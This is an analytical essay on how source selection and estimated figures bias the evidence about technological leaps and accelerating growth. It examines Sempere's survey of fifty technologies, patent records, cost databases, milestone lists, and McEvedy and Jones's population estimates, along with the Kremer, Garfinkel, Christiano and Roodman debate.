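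### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere had already warned that the *Great Eastern* couldn't help establish a base rate, because people had suggested it precisely for being surprising. Sempere thought it might be better to go through a general list. Sempere's *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020), a later attempt to do this, covers 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The editors who compiled the list were probably not thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read mostly the Wikipedia entry for each technology, then judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none.

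| Sempere's rating of the likely or possible jump | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 | Aviation, printing, aluminium, radar |
| Medium | 9 | Steam engines, glass, railways |
| Small | 11 | Bicycles, candles, telescopes |
| Probably none | 18 | Ceramics, telephones, roller coasters |

Twelve big jumps among 50 technologies is a rate of 24%. These were quick judgements, so Sempere assumed that a more thorough investigation would confirm about a third of them as large and robust. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to roughly 10%. In the table of selection ratios above, AI Impacts' 32% would also fall to roughly 10% if trends with jumps had been about four times as likely to be chosen as trends without them. Sempere then raised the estimate to about 30% for AI, based on forecasting experience rather than the sample.

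Sempere's sample avoids the most obvious fault of the AI Impacts set, but Wikipedia editors have their own biases. Sempere mentions a tendency to pick what comes easily to mind and to favour the English-speaking world. According to a note on wind power, the method is also biased against old, non-European technology with unclear descriptions. Sempere also suspects that someone with an interest in leaps will see too many of them. The list includes a few technologies that could hardly have leapt, such as perpetual motion machines, which don't work, and nanotechnology, which Sempere thinks hasn't got started. Leaving out both would only raise the 24% to 25%.

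A larger difficulty is that a "big" change isn't quite the same as a discontinuity in a metric. Petroleum qualifies as big because its use began to grow quickly around 1850, though people had known about it since ancient times. The car qualifies because Henry Ford made production much faster, and radar because it improved so quickly through several versions during the Second World War. AI Impacts would have had to find a metric for each of these, and some might have turned out to be changes in the rate of progress rather than discontinuities.

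Sempere thinks that AI Impacts was too strict. The "robust" label requires a clear departure from a well-established trend, which excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data. Sempere gives the example of the fall in book prices after Gutenberg's printing press, which AI Impacts didn't accept as a large robust discontinuity because an earlier fall makes the trend hard to read.

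The objection is right in principle, but excluding discontinuities that aren't robust affects the number of leaps much more than the share of trends that had one. By AI Impacts' figures, if every large discontinuity were real, robust or not, the share of trends with one would rise from 32% to 39%, or 15 of 38, while the number of events behind them would rise from 10 to 29. Neither figure includes the suggestions for which the researchers found no data, so any real leap among those is missing from the study.

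An AI Impacts researcher replied in the comments that Sempere's quick survey was roughly equivalent to the first half of the AI Impacts process, which is picking promising candidates from all technologies. AI Impacts' 32% would then be the share of candidates that held up on closer study in the second half. Multiplying 24% by 32% gives about 8%. The researcher also noted that AI Impacts had studied eight of Sempere's fifty technologies, seven of which Sempere had rated as big. Three of them had large robust discontinuities. Using three in seven instead of 32% gives about 10%, although Sempere pointed out that eight cases are too few to tell such rates apart.

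The researcher's main worry was that Sempere's list mixes broad categories, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad category can easily contain at least one leap even if leaps are rare. Suppose it covers 20 separate technologies, each with a 5% chance of a leap. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A base rate from broad categories would be much too high for a single technology. The researcher thought AI might reasonably count as a broad category, but added that a leap in one area of AI, such as diagnosing cancer, might not matter much for safety.

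Sempere then sorted the list by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories. Medium jumps were more common in the broad categories than in the narrow ones (29% against 10%), and small jumps were rarer (14% against 28%). Sempere suggested that broad fields have more places where a leap can happen, but that each leap moves the whole field less. The test is weak because it compares five big jumps among 21 broad categories with seven among 29 narrow ones.

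### The empty centuries

Sempere dated the first big jump in each of the 12 technologies. Printing comes first, in 1450, and petroleum next, in 1850. The other ten fall between 1886 and 1984. Sempere took the gap between printing and petroleum to suggest that such jumps were once uncommon. But those four centuries include the Scientific Revolution and most of the Industrial Revolution, so the gap may instead reflect which technologies were on the list.

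Much of the lateness of the jumps comes from the choice of technologies. Six of the 12 technologies, including radar, transistors and nuclear weapons, began after 1850, so they couldn't have jumped earlier. The list of fifty technologies omits textiles, steel and surface ships, all of which changed a great deal in the period. The dates also leave out smaller jumps. Sempere rates the steam engine as a possible medium jump, commenting that James Watt's improvements "seem dramatic", and rates the bicycle of 1817 and the candle-making machine of 1834 as small jumps.

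Other series have leaps in the same centuries. In earlier work, Sempere found that an expedition in 1586 cut the time needed to sail round the world by the equivalent of 203 or 240 years of progress, depending on the shape of the trend. AI Impacts lists a jump equivalent to 1,465 years of progress in the speed of messages across the Atlantic, from Columbus's second voyage in 1493. It also lists balloon flights in 1784 and 1803 that each raised the altitude record by the equivalent of more than a thousand years of progress. Sempere dates the first big jump in aviation to the Wright brothers, more than a century after those balloons.

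The data behind these jumps are too poor to prove that jumps were common in the period. Sempere is confident in the circumnavigation series only from 1870. AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity in the roughly 4,500 years between the Pyramid of Djoser and the *Great Eastern*, but those centuries are so badly recorded that few jumps could have passed its test. The gap in Sempere's list is therefore only weak evidence that jumps were rare before 1850, though they may well have become more frequent afterwards.

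The estimated yearly chance of a big jump changes about tenfold depending on how a forecaster treats those centuries. Sempere's 12 technologies took an average of 1,055 years from their first mention to their first big jump, which suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year. When Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or later for younger technologies, the average wait was 88 years and the chance about 1% a year. Both figures apply only to technologies that eventually had a big jump. Combining the 1% figure with the 10% chance of a large robust jump gives about 0.1% a year for a technology we know nothing else about.

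### What patents leave out

Patents are the usual alternative to hand-picked cases, because patent offices have long kept dated and classified records. To test how much invention patents cover, Moser used the catalogues of world's fairs, where people exhibited new products whether or not they had patented them. For the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, local committees chose exhibits for their novelty and usefulness. Moser recorded all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits. The catalogue marks the British patents, and Moser looked for the American ones by matching exhibitors' names, addresses and products with patent records.

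| Industry, 1851 | British exhibits with a patent | American exhibits with a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 5% | 0% |
| Textiles | 7% | 6% |
| Food processing | 8% | 7% |
| Manufacturing machinery | 30% | 40% |
| All industries | 11% | 15% |

Moser reports the same British result in *Innovation without Patents* (2012), where 89% of the exhibits had no patent. Higher-quality exhibits were patented somewhat more often, but only 16% of the British exhibits that won awards had a patent. Cost does not explain much either, because inventors in Britain and the United States patented at similar rates and in the same industries, even though a British patent could cost sixty times as much as an American one.

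Moser's explanation is that inventors had little reason to patent what they could keep secret. Machines were hard to keep secret because a rival could take them apart. Isaac Singer needed only 11 days to work out how a competitor's sewing machine functioned. Chemists and dyers could protect their secrets more easily. European dyers couldn't copy madder red, a dye from the Indus Valley, because making it took 30 secret steps. Inventors with such secrets may also have avoided world's fairs, in which case the true share of inventions with patents was even lower than 11%.

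Patent counts understate past invention, especially where secrets were easy to keep. They can also make invention appear to speed up when it didn't. None of the American chemical exhibits of 1851 had patents, but 16% did in 1893 and 18% in 1915. Moser argues that the periodic table of 1869 and better chemical analysis made secrets easier to uncover, so chemists turned to patents. A historian who counted only patents would see American chemical invention grow very fast from almost nothing, even if chemists had been inventing at a steady rate.

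National laws also distort patent counts. Switzerland and Denmark had no patent laws in 1851, so a count of their domestic patents would show no inventions. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, Moser recalls being struck by how innovative countries without patent laws were. Some had many exhibits for their population and won a high share of the awards. According to *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, inventors in these countries concentrated on fields where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments.

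The 11% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole nineteenth century. Giacomo Domini, in *Exhibitions, patents, and innovation in the early twentieth century* (2019), points out that many later fairs followed a French model and accepted exhibits that weren't new, so their catalogues are a poorer guide to invention. He also cites a study of New York's Crystal Palace exhibition, which found that three-fifths of the American exhibitors showed patented products. That study counted exhibitors rather than exhibits, so someone with several products needed only one patent to qualify. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the patented share varied a lot with the event and its participants.

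Simple patent counts are a particularly poor guide to technological leaps because they give every patent the same weight. United States patent 8,294 covered Singer's improvement to the sewing machine, and by 1880 a third of American households owned a machine based on it. The next patent, 8,295, covered an improvement in roof construction that hardly anybody used. Counting how often later patents cite each one can help to separate major inventions from minor ones, although many early citations are missing.

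### Which technologies have a price series

Cost databases avoid some of these problems because they track how far each technology improved. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled cost and production figures for 62 technologies and tested six formulas for predicting costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took most of their data from the same database. For many past dates, they forecast each technology's cost from the few years of data before that date, then compared the forecast with the actual cost. They found that trends sometimes break, but not so sharply or so often that forecasting is useless. This is some of the best evidence that technological progress is usually smooth.

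The evidence applies to technologies that happen to have a usable price series. Farmer and Lafond say they chose data mainly by availability. Chemistry accounts for 39 of the 53 technologies in their main analysis, counting the metals they class under it, although the chemical industry barely appears in the patents of 1851. The chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* tracks performance instead of cost, but it also sought long series on as many technologies as possible.

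Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but a forecaster who uses the remaining 53 to predict how a new technology will do leaves out those that did not clearly get cheaper. Nuclear power was one of the 13. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. Nuclear electricity has since become two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar modules has fallen about 2,330-fold. Nobody in the late 1950s could have known which of the two would later count as an improving technology, so the past rates of improvement among the 53 are too fast to expect of a new technology.

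Late starts can bias the rates the other way, because a database that begins once a product has an established market can miss the years when it improved fastest. The solar series has 34 yearly figures, from 1980 to 2013, over which the price fell by about 10% a year, or roughly thirtyfold in total. Farmer and Lafond's figure for 1956 implies that the price fell by about 17% a year between then and 1980.

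Cost databases probably also make leaps look rarer than they are. A product has no price until somebody sells it, so the data never include the step from having no such product to having one. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 points, so they are unlikely to include a rare event. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results hardly change when they remove parts of the data. That is reassuring about the series they have, but it isn't evidence about technologies for which nobody recorded prices.

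### Which milestones a compiler lists

Some researchers count important events instead of using measurements. Jonathan Huebner, a US Navy physicist, did this in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) and concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873. According to the magazine Reason (2005), Huebner used about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology, and also found that American patents per head had peaked in 1915. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038.

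Others have used milestones to argue that change is speeding up. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Theodore Modis describes drawing up 28 "canonical" milestones in the history of the universe from 13 sources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used them in a 2005 book as evidence of an approaching singularity, a point at which technological change becomes extremely fast. The milestones get closer together towards the present, so if each is equally important, as Modis assumed, the pace of change must be rising.

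A compiler who knows recent history better than earlier history will produce a list in which invention seems to speed up, even if the pace never changed. Suppose 40 important inventions appear every century, and the compiler knows all 40 from the last century, 20 from the century before and 10 from the century before that. The number of inventions on the list will double every century.

The way compilers group events can have the same effect. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) uses a version of Modis's list with 27 milestones. One of them, dated to two billion years ago, combines complex cells, sexual reproduction, photosynthesis, oxygen in the atmosphere and plate tectonics. A compiler who listed these separately would have more events in the distant past and less acceleration. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis accepts that such lists may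 suffer from "personal biases" that depend on the compiler's knowledge and specialty. He argues that the events are still significant because somebody picked them out from many others. That may justify each entry, but the argument for acceleration depends on the gaps between entries, which depend on what the compiler left out.

Huebner's list leads to the opposite conclusion partly because he divided the number of innovations by the world's population, which more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. Even if the number of listed innovations per year had stayed constant, the rate per person would have fallen by more than three-quarters. Compilers may also leave out recent inventions because their importance isn't yet clear, which would make the last few decades look less innovative than they were.

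An article that Arthur Magazine republished as *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes Huebner as saying that an innovation the chroniclers of technology don't notice "is probably a minor event". But chroniclers can take decades to notice an important innovation, and many small improvements can add up to a large one.

Huebner's figures agree with those of other compilers. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that the researcher Michael Woodley found correlations of about 0.85 to 0.87 between Huebner's figures and indices drawn from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* and Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. Woodley made a third index from the same history that Huebner used, so its agreement adds little. The other two make it unlikely that Huebner's result comes from the peculiarities of one book. But Murray's figures depend partly on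 how much space encyclopaedias give to each person, and compilers who read the same encyclopaedias will tend to omit the same inventions.

*A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) quotes a response to Huebner from Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who proposed tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said that some of these "have followed exponential trends, some have not". This approach avoids having to decide which inventions are important, but it again limits the study to capabilities that somebody measured.

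## Historical figures that were estimated, not measured

The longest trend that technology forecasters use, that of world population and output since 10,000 BC, consists largely of estimates. Most countries held their first modern census only in the nineteenth century. Apart from a few older counts, such as those of ancient Rome and China, the earlier numbers are imputed, meaning that scholars filled them in from assumptions because no measurement exists. A list of the longest ships, by contrast, may leave some ships out, but somebody measured each ship on it.

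When compared with the past ten thousand years, a burst of growth this century can look like part of an old pattern. But if growth sped up only once, around the Industrial Revolution, there is much less historical reason to expect it to speed up again.

### Growth that rises with size

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses world population growth as evidence about technology. In its simplest model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use every invention, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. For most of history, better technology raised population rather than income per person. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Since population grows in step with technology, and technology improves faster when there are more people, the growth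 rate of population should be proportional to its size.

A more general version of this idea is the equation

g = s·y^B

where g is the yearly growth rate, y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B is how strongly growth responds to size. Kremer's simplest model sets B at 1. The table shows what different values imply for an economy that now grows at 2% a year.

| B | Type of growth | Growth rate once the economy is ten times larger | Years until the curve reaches infinity |
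|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | 2% | Never |
| 0.55 | Superexponential | 7% | 91 |
| 1 | Superexponential, with growth proportional to size | 20% | 50 |

The last column is 1 ÷ (B × g), with g as a fraction. The curve reaches infinity because each doubling takes less time than the one before. When B is 1, each takes half as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Nobody expects infinite output, but any B above zero means growth would become extremely fast unless something interrupted the pattern. Whether B is above zero therefore matters more to a forecaster than whether it is exactly 1.

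Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Much of that fit comes from the last few centuries, when growth sped up so much that almost any theory of acceleration would fit, so Kremer also compared earlier periods. On these figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073% a year from then to 1600. If they are right, growth was already accelerating long before the Industrial Revolution.

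### Where the figures come from

For the years after 10,000 BC, Kremer relied mainly on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases. The book gives population totals for countries or regions at intervals of a century or half-century, often as far back as 400 BC. McEvedy and Jones were open about how rough the figures were, and joked that they hadn't pulled them out of the sky, or at least "not often".

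In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) worked out how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. They often worked backwards from a country's first census, which can be reliable if records of births and deaths survive. Wrigley and Schofield used such records to reconstruct England's population for every year back to 1541. But for most countries McEvedy and Jones had nothing similar, so they had to assume how fast the population had grown. For Burma, the evidence was a 1783 count of houses and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet their book gives populations for more than two thousand years before that.

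The assumed growth was often a round number. Guinnane found that the population change between the years 1 and 1000 was a multiple of 50% for 63% of countries, and exactly 100% for 35% of countries. Coarse rounding explains part of this, since a country listed at 100,000 people can only show growth of 0%, 100%, 200% and so on. But McEvedy and Jones also deliberately gave the same growth to countries they thought were alike. They had no useful data on Afghanistan before the twentieth century, so they gave it half of Iran's population in every year before 1900.

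In other cases they began with the economy and estimated how many people it could have supported. They admitted that their early figures for Poland were based only on general ideas about likely population densities. They also wanted the totals to follow a steadily rising curve. When they disagreed with an earlier author about the first millennium, they argued that their own figure for the year 1 was a better fit for the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth".

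The population figures for prehistory have even less support. According to Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (2023), McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

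England is one of the few places where researchers can check such guesses against a later reconstruction. Guinnane compared the growth rates for England and Wales with those of Wrigley and Schofield.

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% a year | 0.50% a year |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% a year | −0.07% a year |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% a year | 0.26% a year |

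Both sources give average population growth of about 0.23% a year over the whole 150 years. McEvedy and Jones got the total growth right but showed a gradual slowdown, when the population actually grew quickly, shrank slightly and then recovered. Their long-run averages may therefore be better than their critics suggest, at least for well-documented countries, but their estimates can mislead anyone studying whether growth was smooth or uneven.

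### Testing a curve against itself

Suppose a compiler believes that a country had one million people in the year 1 and two million in the year 1000, and fills in the centuries between by assuming steady growth. A researcher who downloads the series will find that the population grew by 0.069% a year in each of the ten centuries, and may conclude that growth was stable. But the series contains only two estimates, and the growth rate between them is constant because the compiler assumed it was. Even if a plague had killed half the population in the sixth century, the series would not show it.

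This kind of circularity biases comparisons toward making the present look unusual. Filling gaps with a smooth curve removes past fluctuations, while measured modern figures retain them. An ordinary modern fluctuation can therefore look like a break from thousands of years of stability.

Kremer recognised the danger of "an implicit model in the minds of those who constructed the data" but thought it did little harm here. As far as McEvedy and Jones had such a model, it was one in which population rises after a major invention and then levels off. If they had filled gaps by assuming exponential growth, that would make it harder to find the acceleration that Kremer's theory predicts. Random errors should also bias the results against the theory. If a population figure is too low, growth in the following period will look too high, so small populations will seem to grow faster than they did.

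This defence works for figures that a compiler has filled in between two sound ones, but the figure for the year 1 is one of the end points in Kremer's comparison. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000, choosing the low first figure to fit a curve of constant growth. If they had instead assumed no growth over that millennium and used 265 million for both years, the growth rate would have been 0.042% a year before the year 1 and 0.045% from then until 1600, and nearly all of the early acceleration would have disappeared.

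Using population to measure technology or economic growth is also circular where McEvedy and Jones guessed the population from their view of the economy. A correlation between the two may only reflect that view. Guinnane gives the example of Colombia, which they assumed always had two-thirds of its region's population before 1500 because of farming conditions there. An economist who used those figures to study how farming affects population would be studying McEvedy and Jones's opinions.

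### How the estimates spread

Kremer obtained similar results with three other sets of population estimates and concluded that the finding was robust to measurement error. But agreement between such series is weak evidence that any of them is right, because the compilers did not work independently. Newberry found that they mostly make small changes to older estimates, which are often revisions of still older ones. Jean-Noël Biraben, who produced a widely used series, explained that he had drawn a curve through published figures for each country and extended it into the past. Colin Clark's estimates are one of the three sets that Kremer used as a check, and the demographer John Durand gave most of them a D, meaning that they rested on assumed growth rates.

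Figures from the *Atlas* also passed into sources that look more authoritative. The economist Angus Maddison, whose tables of population and income since the year 1 are a standard reference, drew heavily on the *Atlas* for the years before 1500. Guinnane found that Maddison had revised 23% of the country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Some revisions were large, such as a doubling of the estimate for Peru's population in 1000. For Africa, though, Maddison preferred McEvedy and Jones to earlier compilers because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process". He agreed with their view of the African economy but offered no separate evidence for it.

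Estimates of early world output depend on the same population figures. DeLong (1998) took population from Kremer. According to Newberry, DeLong then calculated incomes for earlier times from the relationship between population and income per head in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, used Kremer's population series in a model of very long-run growth. Because all three works rely on the same set of guesses about population, a pattern that appears in all of them is not independently confirmed.

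Rounding introduces another error. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below a million to the nearest 100,000 and those above 100 million to the nearest five million, so the error can reach 50,000 for a small country and 2.5 million for a very large one. Classical error in the outcome leaves a fitted trend unbiased, but economists can't rely on that result here because the rounding error depends on the true population. Guinnane simulated the populations that rounding might have hidden. The rounding error was correlated with the true population in 72% to 94% of the simulations, depending on the year and the assumed pattern of errors, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

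Rounding distorts growth rates most for small countries. The *Atlas* gives Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%, but after allowing for rounding, the true increase could be from under 20% to about 60%. Rounding matters much less for the world total. An error of 2.5 million is only 1.5% of the 170 million people estimated for the year 1, so the main problem there is the estimate itself.

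Some economists added further error by dividing regional totals among modern countries. One method, used for estimates as far back as the year 1000, assumes that each country's share of its regional total was the same in the past as in a recent year. Guinnane tested it on American states, whose populations are known. Using 1970 shares to estimate 1900 populations gave a figure 20% too low for the median state.

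Guinnane then checked whether these invented country figures affected Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's well-known 2011 finding that the arrival of the potato increased population in the parts of Europe, Asia and Africa suited to growing it. About three-quarters of their African observations came from regional totals split in this way. When Guinnane removed these, the estimated effect fell only from 0.0325 to 0.0296, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, mainly because the estimate became less precise. Removing the split-up observations from every continent raised it to 0.0575, which was significant. The potato may well have increased population, but the African figures made the evidence look stronger than it was.

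### How much one bad number matters

An error in a single population figure changes the growth rates on both sides of it, and its effect depends on how many years each rate covers. Suppose the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times the estimate. The change in the yearly growth rate is the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405, divided by the number of years:

over the 1,500 years after the year 1: 0.405 ÷ 1,500 = 0.027 percentage points a year

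over the 10,000 years before it: 0.405 ÷ 10,000 = 0.004 percentage points a year

In Kremer's figures, world population grew by 0.037% a year before the year 1 and by 0.061% a year between then and 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 50% above his estimate, the earlier rate would be 0.042% and the later rate 0.034%, so growth would have slowed after the year 1 instead of speeding up. If it was 231 million, which is 36% above the estimate, the two rates would be equal.

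Errors of this size are quite possible. The U.S. Census Bureau lists estimates of world population in the year 1 that range from 170 million, the McEvedy and Jones figure, to 400 million. The next table shows how the result changes with the estimate used, assuming a population of four million in 10,000 BC in every case.

| Compiler | Year 1 (millions) | 1500 (millions) | Growth a year before year 1 | Growth a year, 1–1500 |
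|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 425 | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Biraben | 255 | 460 | 0.042% | 0.039% |
| United Nations, 1999 | 300 | 500 | 0.043% | 0.034% |

Only McEvedy and Jones's estimates show world population growing faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. But the comparison depends on the population in 10,000 BC, for which estimates range from one to ten million. With ten million, Biraben's figures would also show a slight acceleration, from 0.032% to 0.039% a year. The estimates are therefore too uncertain to establish whether growth sped up.

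Errors in population estimates have little effect on the average growth rate over a long span, as Kremer points out. Even if the estimate for 300,000 BC is wrong by a factor of ten, the average rate from then until 10,000 BC changes by less than 0.001 percentage points a year. We can therefore be confident that average growth was extremely slow in prehistory. But an average over 290,000 years doesn't show whether population rose steadily or repeatedly boomed and collapsed.

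### What remains if the early figures go

Garfinkel tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of agriculture until the twentieth century. He accepts that growth sped up a great deal around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700, B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but includes both steady exponential growth and substantial acceleration. Garfinkel doesn't put much weight on the result because the data are so unreliable.

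Adding the later data does not settle whether growth rose in proportion to population. Garfinkel points out that if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the same method would still find a B above zero. We would expect Kremer's good fit over the whole of history if growth had risen in proportion to population, but we might also see it if growth had changed only once.

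In comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very noisy and that an error of a factor of 1.5 could remove the apparent acceleration. He pointed out that population rose 2.5-fold over that period in Kremer's figures, and that at the same rate it would have risen about 450-fold in the preceding 10,000 years. The estimates show only a 42-fold rise, so growth must have been slower before the year 1. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a 100-fold rise, which Christiano considers much more plausible.

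Christiano thinks that losing these figures removes one piece of support for continuous acceleration and mostly returns us to what we believed before seeing them. He already preferred continuous acceleration because it needs only one rule, whereas the main alternative divides history into three eras, each with its own growth rate, and has to specify when each began. He also suspects that people take the three eras seriously only because of traditional accounts of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which rest on the kind of guesswork that Garfinkel criticises. And he argues that the data since 1500, which are better, clearly show acceleration.

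Garfinkel thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies were so unlike one another that their growth may have had different causes. For example, nomadic foragers could not accumulate draft animals and other farm capital, and farming societies had neither fossil fuels nor organised research. Christiano objected that if many separate things had to change, they would probably have changed at different times, and growth would have accelerated gradually. Garfinkel answered that historians generally think many of them did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody has fully explained why.

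He also disputed how much the data since 1500 can show. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population in that decade differed by up to 15%. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably increased population in Europe and Asia after 1500, and this boost may have been a one-off. If the shift from farming to industry took several centuries, growth would have accelerated during that time even without any older trend.

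In the Census Bureau's list of world population estimates, growth was more than three times as fast between 1500 and 1900 as between the years 1 and 1500, even with the estimates least favourable to acceleration. An acceleration of that size can't be a mistake in the figures. Its timing is much less clear, because estimates for 1750 range from 629 million to 961 million.

| Estimates for 1500, 1750 and 1900 (millions) | Growth a year, 1500–1750 | Growth a year, 1750–1900 |
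|---|---|---|
| 540, 629, 1,762 | 0.06% | 0.69% |
| 425, 720, 1,625 (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.21% | 0.54% |
| 425, 961, 1,550 | 0.33% | 0.32% |

The top row suggests an abrupt change after 1750, the middle row a more gradual acceleration, and the bottom row a change around 1500 followed by steady growth. The top and bottom rows combine extreme estimates from different compilers, so neither is likely to be right. But the range of estimates is wide enough to weaken Christiano's argument for the period before 1900. The evidence is better for the twentieth century, when population growth rose to about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell.

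Some of Kremer's evidence does not depend on ancient population figures. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Europe, Asia and Africa. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans arrived around 1500, and they did. Europe, Asia and Africa ranked first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24. The regions also differed in many other ways, including which plants and animals people could domesticate. The comparison makes Kremer's mechanism more credible, but it can't show whether the world's growth rate rose gradually or in steps.

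### Roodman's statistical model

The economist David Roodman thinks the debate needs an explicit statistical model. Almost any curve can fit history if we attribute every mismatch to random error, so a test has to state how those errors should behave. For example, if a curve predicts that population will level off in 1950 but population keeps rising, every later error will be in the same direction, which is a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. Roodman credits Kremer with checking for such patterns, which few other researchers in this field have done.

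In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Roodman built his own model using world output since 10,000 BC. The model allows random shocks, such as a plague, to affect all later growth. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. If the pattern continued, output would most likely become infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman does not believe this will happen, but he treats the result as a sign that growth could be very unstable.

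Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution fitted the earlier pattern. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated many possible futures, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and output in both years was above the 90th percentile. If the model were correct, the chance of three particular results in a row all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that the model can't fully account for changes that large and sudden. This brings him closer to Garfinkel, and he has said that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes.

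Estimated figures may have made 1820 look more surprising than it was. Roodman's first figure for output, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is an estimated four million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Many later figures also depend on assumed populations and incomes. If these assumptions hide past booms and slumps, the model will underestimate how much growth normally varies, and a real boom will look too unusual. Nobody knows how large this effect is. The margin of 16 years around 2047 has a similar weakness, because it can't allow for mistakes that all the compilers shared. Roodman concedes the data are so bad that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from an informal argument.

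The disagreement may matter less for forecasts than it first appears. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker but would survive if history turned out to be a series of distinct eras rather than one continuous acceleration. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from such eras and found that a new one might begin within a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or less. However, his forecast depends on the pattern of only two or three past changes, and the early growth rates come from the same doubtful figures. Christiano's conclusion is more modest. He thinks the long-run record should mainly stop people from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and that whether growth will accelerate soon depends on what is happening in technology now.

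### Newer studies of the old numbers

Researchers continue to find precise patterns in these estimates. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted curves to population figures since 10,000 BC, using the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) for the years before 1800. Newberry had found an earlier version of HYDE to be essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones for most of history. Yakovenko concludes that population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated slowly, he concludes, and switched to a much faster kind around 1693.

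*Verhulst Equation and the Universal Pattern for the Global Population Growth* (2024) instead reports that the growth rate rose 4.6-fold around 4700 BC, in the middle of the seven thousand years that Yakovenko describes as steady exponential growth. The Census Bureau lists estimates for 5000 BC that range from 5 million to 20 million. If the population was four million in 10,000 BC, the lower figure implies growth of 0.0045% a year over the next five thousand years, and the higher one implies 0.032%. Growth then had to speed up sharply after 5000 BC to reach the 14 million that McEvedy and Jones give for 3000 BC if the lower figure is right, whereas the population had to fall if the higher one is. Neither study can establish which happened, because there was no count of the population and fitting a better curve can't replace one.

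*Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (Mishra and Tol, 2026) examines how HYDE spreads people across the map. HYDE's makers have not published their smoothing method, so Mishra and Tol had to reconstruct it. They noticed modern US state borders in HYDE's population map for 10,000 BC. The map evidently reflects where people lived in recent times as well as whatever we know about the distant past.

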